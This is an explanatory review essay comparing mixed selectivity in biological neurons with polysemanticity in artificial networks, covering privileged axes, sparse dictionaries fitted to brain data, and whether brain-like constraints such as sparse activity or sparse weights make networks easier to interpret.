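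Rigotti's team found that such neurons raise the dimensionality of the population's activity, meaning the number of independent ways it varies. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of distinctions a simple readout can make grows exponentially with dimensionality.

In the earlier example with two odours, a cell that fired only for their mixture let a readout treat the mixture differently from its ingredients. Logicians call this kind of problem "exclusive or". A monkey faces the same kind of problem if it has to press a lever for picture A under rule 1 and for picture B under rule 2, but not otherwise.

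| Situation | Neuron 1 (picture B) | Neuron 2 (rule 2) | Neuron 3 (B under rule 2) | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The readout triggers a press if its weighted total exceeds a threshold. It can't work with only neurons 1 and 2 because, whatever the weights, the totals for the two "yes" rows add up to the same amount as the totals for the two "no" rows. The "yes" totals therefore can't both be above the threshold while the "no" totals are both below it. With neuron 3, weights of −1, −1 and 2 give totals of 0, −1, −1 and 0, and a threshold of −0.5 separates them.

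A neuron that only added neurons 1 and 2 together would not have helped, because the readout can already add them. This is why *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term for nonlinear mixing.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations above into "press" and "don't press", and a readout from pure neurons can produce 14 of them. With three two-way variables it can produce 104 out of 256, and with four, 1,882 out of 65,536. A readout from enough nonlinear mixed neurons can produce all of them.

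*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) calls mixed selectivity the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. The two look alike in recordings of a single unit, but their usual explanations are nearly opposite. Superposition, the usual explanation for polysemanticity, would let a network fit many features into fewer dimensions. Nonlinear mixing, the usual explanation for mixed selectivity, gives a few variables more dimensions than they strictly need. Difficulty in describing a prefrontal neuron is therefore no reason to conclude that the brain is short of neurons.

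Researchers disagree about how common this mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in both areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* looked at selectivity for a number, its position in the sequence and the decision, and found some prefrontal neurons selective for only one of these and others that combined them. The mixtures also aren't entirely random. Lindsay and colleagues report that models in which cells receive fixed random inputs, roughly as in the fly's mushroom body, only partly explain the selectivity of the monkeys' neurons.

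### Does it matter which neuron does what?

To judge whether a neuron is readable, someone has to decide what counts as a meaning. Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and colleagues developed a test that avoids this decision by checking whether the same response patterns appear in separate networks. If single neurons are interchangeable mixtures, two networks could represent the same information but divide it among their neurons in unrelated ways, whereas if single neurons are special, each one should have a close counterpart in the other network. The researchers call the second possibility "privileged axes" because each neuron's activity is one axis of the space in which they plot the population's activity.

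Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, set out the method:

1. Show the same inputs to two networks and record every unit's responses.
2. Match units across the networks so that the matched pairs correlate as strongly as possible. When the networks differ in size, a unit can be shared among several partners.
3. Rotate one network's activity at random, which turns each unit into a mixture of all the others but keeps every distance between inputs the same.
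4. Match the units again. If the correlation falls, the original axes were special.

Suppose two networks each have the colour neuron and shape neuron from the earlier example, and colour and shape vary independently. Each neuron correlates perfectly with its match in the other network. If one network's responses are rotated by 45 degrees, the highest correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other falls to 0.71. Representational similarity analysis would not detect this rotation.

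Khosla and Williams applied this test to image networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture or training pictures. In each case, the match was best with the original neurons and worsened steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to several brain systems. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also kept the number of active neurons low, so the privileged axes are partly the ones along which the code is sparse.

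Khosla and Williams acknowledge that most hidden units have no evident meaning, even though their responses recur across networks. A privileged neuron could respond to the same hard-to-interpret mixture in every network, so being privileged does not make it readable.

Language models pass the test less convincingly. De Varda and colleagues compared 12 of them with one another, with brain scans of people reading sentences, and with linguistic properties such as correct grammar. The first two comparisons gave these average correlations:

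| Comparison | After random rotation | Original axes |
|---|---|---|
| Between language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| With brain scans, first experiment | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| With brain scans, second experiment | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The original axes did better in every pair of models and for every model in both brain experiments, but a rotation chosen to maximize the match did better still. In vision, the original axes come much closer to the best possible match. De Varda's team suggests that language may require more mixing because the same activity has to support grammar, meaning and reasoning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the team studied the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on each number separately. The MLP neurons whose readability is in dispute might show a stronger preference for the original axes.

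Nonlinearities such as ReLU are the obvious explanation for privileged axes, since they act on each neuron's activity separately rather than on mixtures of neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that a hard task leaves a network few solutions, which can make separate systems agree even at the level of single units. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching a reference network's neurons and others for differing from them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, which supports the idea that the axes are useful. But the measure of matching also reflects the population as a whole, so the networks rewarded for differing may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

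Other evidence points to the training procedure. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found specialized, brain-like units in layers whose outputs don't pass through a nonlinearity. Even in networks with the same architecture, the degree of specialization depended on training. One possible cause is the optimizer, which often scales the change to each weight separately and so treats individual units differently from combinations of units.

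*Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* found more agreement at the level of the population, using recordings from 244 electrode contacts in 19 human patients. The similarities between responses to different pictures, which a rotation leaves unchanged, were the most consistent feature across individuals. Each contact pools the activity of many cells, so the result can't show what single neurons have in common.

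### Sparse dictionaries meet brain data

If brain cells mix variables, the methods that interpretability researchers use on language models might help us interpret brains too. The most direct approach is to fit a sparse code to neural recordings. Researchers at the Kempner Institute at Harvard published an autoencoder for this purpose in *Neuron* in 2025. It is "unrolled", meaning each layer carries out one step of the search for the best sparse code. This makes it closer to Olshausen and Field's program than to the one-pass encoder of an ordinary SAE.

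Most other work applies the dictionary to an artificial model and compares the result with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its response may not show how selective each neuron is. For example, a voxel that responds to everything may contain a mix of highly selective cells, and the cells in a voxel that responds only to faces may each respond to particular combinations of features.

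In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) studied brain scans of people listening to stories. Researchers usually predict each voxel's response from dense word embeddings, but the resulting weights are hard to interpret because different combinations of overlapping meanings can produce identical predictions. Zeng and Gallant converted each embedding into a longer, sparse list of non-negative values, one for each "concept atom". The new model predicted the scans as well as the old one, and its weights showed directly which concepts drove each voxel. It could also separate the overlapping maps for time, space and number.

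The dictionary in this study came from the embeddings, so its atoms are a clearer vocabulary for describing the brain's responses, not parts found in the brain. As with Murphy's word embeddings, sparseness improved readability but not the predictions.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained SAEs on six vision models and looked for the unit that best matched each voxel in eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.24, which corresponds to only 6% of the variation in a voxel's responses. Units that matched face-selective regions responded to faces, and similar matches appeared for bodies, words, scenes and food. However, the comparison used the units' values before the ReLU sets most of them to zero. It therefore shows that some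 directions in the models resemble some voxels, but it doesn't test whether the brain uses the same sparse code.

### What researchers can do to each kind of network

Researchers have far better access to artificial neurons than to biological ones, and that access may matter more for understanding a neuron than how selectively it responds.

| | Language model | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every activation, exactly | About 1,000 neurons per monkey in the V1 imaging study |
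| Repeating an input | Same activity each time | Correlation of 0.40 between one trial and the average in mouse V1 |
| Number of inputs | 10 billion tokens in the Goodfire study | 2,250 pictures in the monkey study |
| Changing activity | Any neuron, to any value | Fewer than half of the targeted cells responded to the laser in the mouse study |

A person would need about 317 years to see 10 billion pictures at one per second without a break. A researcher can also copy a model, alter one neuron in the copy, and compare the two on the same input. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is to design an input that should produce a chosen level of firing. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reports a test of this kind in monkeys. Several AI models had seemed equally good at predicting neural activity, but differed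 when researchers used them to create images meant to control it.

These differences also bias any comparison of how selective the two kinds of neuron are. Auditors of language models search billions of words for exceptions to a neuron's apparent pattern, while a patient sees only dozens of pictures. A fairer test would apply the neuroscientist's limits to an artificial network by picking neurons at random, showing the network 80 pictures, and counting the neurons that seem to respond to only one thing. Many polysemantic neurons would be counted, because the pictures wouldn't include their other triggers.

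### A chip whose workings are known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed that complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. The researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether the methods led to the right answer, which nobody can do for a brain. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

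First, an algorithm for finding cell types used the chip's complete wiring diagram to sort its transistors into several groups, some of which corresponded to real functions, such as storing information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how it processes instructions.

Jonas and Kording next disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and the others did not, so Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading".

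It is easy to make the same mistake with a concept cell. A neuron that fires only for Jennifer Aniston among the pictures shown may be a detector for her, or it may be part of a more general operation that only her picture required. Jonas and Kording note that simpler tasks, such as making the chip repeat one calculation, could have made their experiment more informative. Neuroscientists can rarely use tasks that simple, because even simple behaviour involves attention, perception and movement together.

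A processor is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. It runs whatever program is in its memory, so it uses the same transistors for every game. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections, which might make single neurons more informative than single transistors. But the chip has no random noise and far fewer parts than a brain, both of which should have made it easier to analyse.

An accurate record of what neurons respond to can still mislead researchers about which features matter. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that learned representations can be biased towards simple features, which appear more strongly and consistently than complex ones. Suppose a brain or model relies equally on an object's colour and on an exclusive-or of two other properties. A researcher who looked for the strongest signals might find colour at once and miss the exclusive-or.

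## Do brain-like constraints make a network easier to interpret?

Neuroscientists have to study brains as they are, but AI researchers can give a network one brain-like property and compare it with a similar network that lacks it. They have tested sparse activity, firing rates that can't fall below zero, and connections that are few or short. Each of these restricts what a network can do, so a fair test compares networks that do their task equally well, or at least accounts for any performance lost to the constraint.

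### Sparse activity

In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the function that each neuron applies to its total input. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) gives the formula:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

As in attention, the softmax gives each total a share in proportion to its exponential. In a layer of four neurons, if one has a total of 4 and the others 0, it gets a 95% share and outputs about 3.8. If all four have a total of 1, each gets a 25% share and outputs 0.25. A signal in one neuron passes almost intact, while the same amount spread over four shrinks to a quarter. Training should therefore tend to give each feature its own neuron.

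*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at language. But the design also rescaled a layer's outputs to a standard size, which could restore the strength of faint activity spread over many neurons. Some features therefore survived in small activations that a person looking at the strongest ones would miss.

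Models that perform equally well can also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings* describes an experiment that joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining early SoLU layers to later layers with GELU, a common smooth function, consistently gave a higher loss than joining early GELU layers to later SoLU layers. Ordinary tests did not easily reveal this difference in what the layers could express.

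A hard limit on the number of active neurons prevents the rest from being weakly active. But Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argued that when neurons are scarce, a network can lower its prediction loss by using the same neuron for several features. If they are right, even a neuron that is active alone can be polysemantic, and sparse activity should do more for interpretability in a much wider layer.

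In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested that combination in a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, and for every token it keeps the eight largest activations (about 0.1%) and sets the rest to zero. The researchers picked 100 neurons at random and had another language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most. That model then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron, as half of them did.

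| Model | Neurons per block | Active per token | Passages sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. Width alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from limiting activity. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to predict text equally well. Across the 35 models the team trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Very wide, very sparse layers also waste neurons. In the chosen model, 3.5% of neurons almost never fired, compared with 22.9% at twice the width.

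The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. One of them was a neuron for hunger, and forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to meet the same 95% standard, with a median of 12.

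SAEs with partly random dictionaries have scored as well on automated tests, but here the units are the model's own neurons. A more serious limitation is that the text is children's stories, which contain far fewer things to represent than internet text does, so 8,192 neurons can represent a larger share of them.

The same team trained an ordinary dense layer to copy one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, which is direct evidence that fitting a computation into fewer neurons can make them polysemantic.

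Because this model's sparse neurons are known, researchers can also check an SAE against them, which they can't do in other language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer's output, using the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. On average, a real neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.465 (an angle of about 62 degrees) with the closest SAE entry. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 (about 45 degrees). Both methods recovered the model's readable units only roughly.

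### Positive firing rates and the cost of activity

A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed that these two constraints together can lead each neuron to represent a single factor, meaning a property that varies independently of the others.

In one example, two neurons must represent an object's horizontal position h and vertical position v, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Energy is the sum of the two neurons' average squared activities.

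| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.8h − 0.6v + 1.4 | 0.6h + 0.8v + 1.4 | 4.59 |
| Separate | h + 1 | v + 1 | 2.67 |

The constants are background firing rates, set just high enough to keep each neuron's rate from going negative. Without its background rate, the first mixed neuron would fall to −1.4 when h is −1 and v is 1. A neuron that represents only h never falls below −1, so it needs less background firing. If negative rates were possible, neither arrangement would need background firing and both would use the same energy, 0.67, so separating the factors would not save energy.

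The separate arrangement also uses less energy if energy use depends on the number of spikes rather than on squared activity, because average firing adds up to 2 in the separate arrangement and 2.8 in the mixed one. In Lennie's budget, most energy use does depend on the number of spikes.

The proof assumes that the factors are independent and have the same symmetric range, and that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. It also fixes the total variance of the activity, since otherwise the network could reduce its energy use by setting all activity to zero. A more general theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them, with a fixed limit on the size of the output weights.

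The published version of that second theorem was wrong because it did not require activity to be a weighted sum of the factors. A correction gives a counterexample with four neurons. One fires in proportion to h + v when that sum is positive, another fires in proportion to its magnitude when it is negative, and the other two do the same for h − v. No neuron needs a background rate, so this mixed code uses half the energy of the best code that meets the corrected theorem's conditions. Splitting h and v themselves into positive and negative halves would use the same energy, so minimizing energy here doesn't favour neurons that each represent one factor.

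For most artificial networks, the evidence that brain-like constraints make neurons easier to interpret comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on scrambled mixtures of six factors. The hidden neurons separated the factors only when the researchers combined all three constraints of non-negative activity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. When the scrambling was non-linear, later layers separated the factors but early layers did not. On a standard set of computer-generated images with six factors, networks with these constraints matched or beat many methods designed to separate factors, and they still reconstructed the images well. None of these tests involved language or a large model.

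### When sparseness separates and when it mixes

In the same experiments, neither penalties that encourage sparse activity nor sparse weights separated the factors. This seems to contradict the results from the children's stories, but a calculation with h and v shows how both can be right. If activity can be negative as well as positive, and the penalty is the sum of its absolute values, then using one neuron for h and one for v gives an average penalty of 1. If the neurons instead represent the two equal mixtures, (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2, the average falls to 0.94, so the penalty slightly favours mixing.

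That holds for properties that always have some value, as position does. If only one of the two properties is present at a time and the other is exactly zero, mixing them activates two neurons instead of one and raises the penalty by 41%. Whittington's team found this difference. When the data consisted of categories that could only occur one at a time, a sparsity penalty did give each neuron its own category.

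Much of language is like the second case. For example, few sentences mention a loud noise, and one neuron in the sparse story model responds to loud noises. Sparse activity should therefore help separate features that are usually absent, but there is less reason to expect it to separate properties that are always present, such as the length of the text so far.

The theory also makes a prediction about brains. Rodents have grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, and object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. A model with the three constraints developed a separate group of units resembling each type when the objects' positions changed between environments, because location and objects were then independent. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like patterns shifted to line up with them. Real grid cells shift towards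 rewards in some experiments but not others, and Whittington's team points out that the animals whose grid cells shifted had been running the same routes between rewards. This explanation came after the results were known, but it suggests why the same constraints could produce specialized cells in one task and mixed ones in another.

### Shorter connections

Long connections take up space and energy in a brain. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which discourages long connections in artificial networks. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection by the size of its weight multiplied by its length. During training, it also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer if that reduces the penalty.

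On small tasks, such as learning simple formulas, the trained networks had modules that were visible in a drawing of their connections. When a formula consisted of independent parts, the network tended to split into separate pieces. Some of this is only a tidier layout, since swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. The penalty simplifies the network itself when it removes connections altogether. Networks also become too large to interpret from a drawing long before they reach the size of a language model.

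### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections but not their length. They trained transformers on Python code. After each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They also mildly limited activity, leaving roughly a quarter of the activations non-zero.

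The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chose between two ways of continuing some code. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

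One circuit determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Its four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough that the researchers thought someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

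Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miss the outer bracket. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the description of the circuit than the circuit's small size, because the mistake wasn't used to work out the description.

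Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and studying each one took a researcher about a day. Even the list circuit, with some minor parts left out, had 283 connections to the rest of the model. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other roles.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because GPUs handle scattered zeros badly. Removing more weights while keeping the total size fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. Limiting activity more strictly helped at first, but beyond a point it worsened the trade-off. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable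 beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, from August 2026, looks for sparse structure in the weights of an existing model rather than training a new one.

### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main comparison with models trained on short English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then ran the same kind of search on a nonsense rule, where the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts of the model were enough to follow this rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 to choose "he" or "she" correctly.

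There was no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled a circuit for it by switching off selected parts. Some parts also changed roles. One was negative for female names in the reduced circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

In another test, the model had to pick the pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. The two people always differed in gender in the sentences Drori used to find the circuits, so a circuit could succeed by checking the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did that, and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have worked in another way.

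These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse weights. Drori also set the unused parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's team held them at their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models the circuit for matching a pronoun then needed about 100 parts. The problem affects OpenAI's prediction about long lists less because the researchers confirmed it in the full model.

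Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They recorded where in a body of text each removal changed the model's predictions, then had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

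| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse weights made a single connection about six times as likely to have a working rule for when its weight matters. Most connections still had no such rule, and the rule doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

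### An architecture modelled on the brain

The Dragon Hatchling, which the AI company Pathway published in September 2025, combines several of these constraints in one language model. Its activations are never negative, and only about 5% are above zero at a time. Its short-term memory consists of connections that change by a Hebbian rule. Pathway trained versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and reported that they performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size.

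Pathway also reported that individual synapses had single meanings. For example, one strengthened when a text mentioned a currency. A few such examples show that some of the model's synapses are readable, but not that the typical one is. Pathway has a commercial interest in the result, so a stronger test would have outsiders pick synapses at random and check descriptions of them on new text, much as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with weights. Even a good result would not show which of the design's many unusual features made the synapses readable.

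### Was it the resemblance to the brain?

Among brain-like constraints, sparse activity in a very wide layer has the strongest evidence for making single neurons readable, and sparse weights have the strongest evidence for making circuits easier to trace. Neither result required copying how a brain works. The sparse story model compares all 8,192 neurons in a block to find the eight most active, and OpenAI's method ranks every weight in a matrix after each training step. Both networks learned by backpropagation. Sparseness saves energy in a brain, but OpenAI's sparse models used hundreds of times more computation than dense ones.

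The fly's Kenyon cells are a counterexample, since they combine all three constraints (sparse activity, few inputs and no negative firing rates) but are not easy to describe. Their wiring is largely random, whereas training could shape what each sparse unit in the artificial networks responded to. In the clearest successes, the artificial networks also had enough units that features didn't have to share them.
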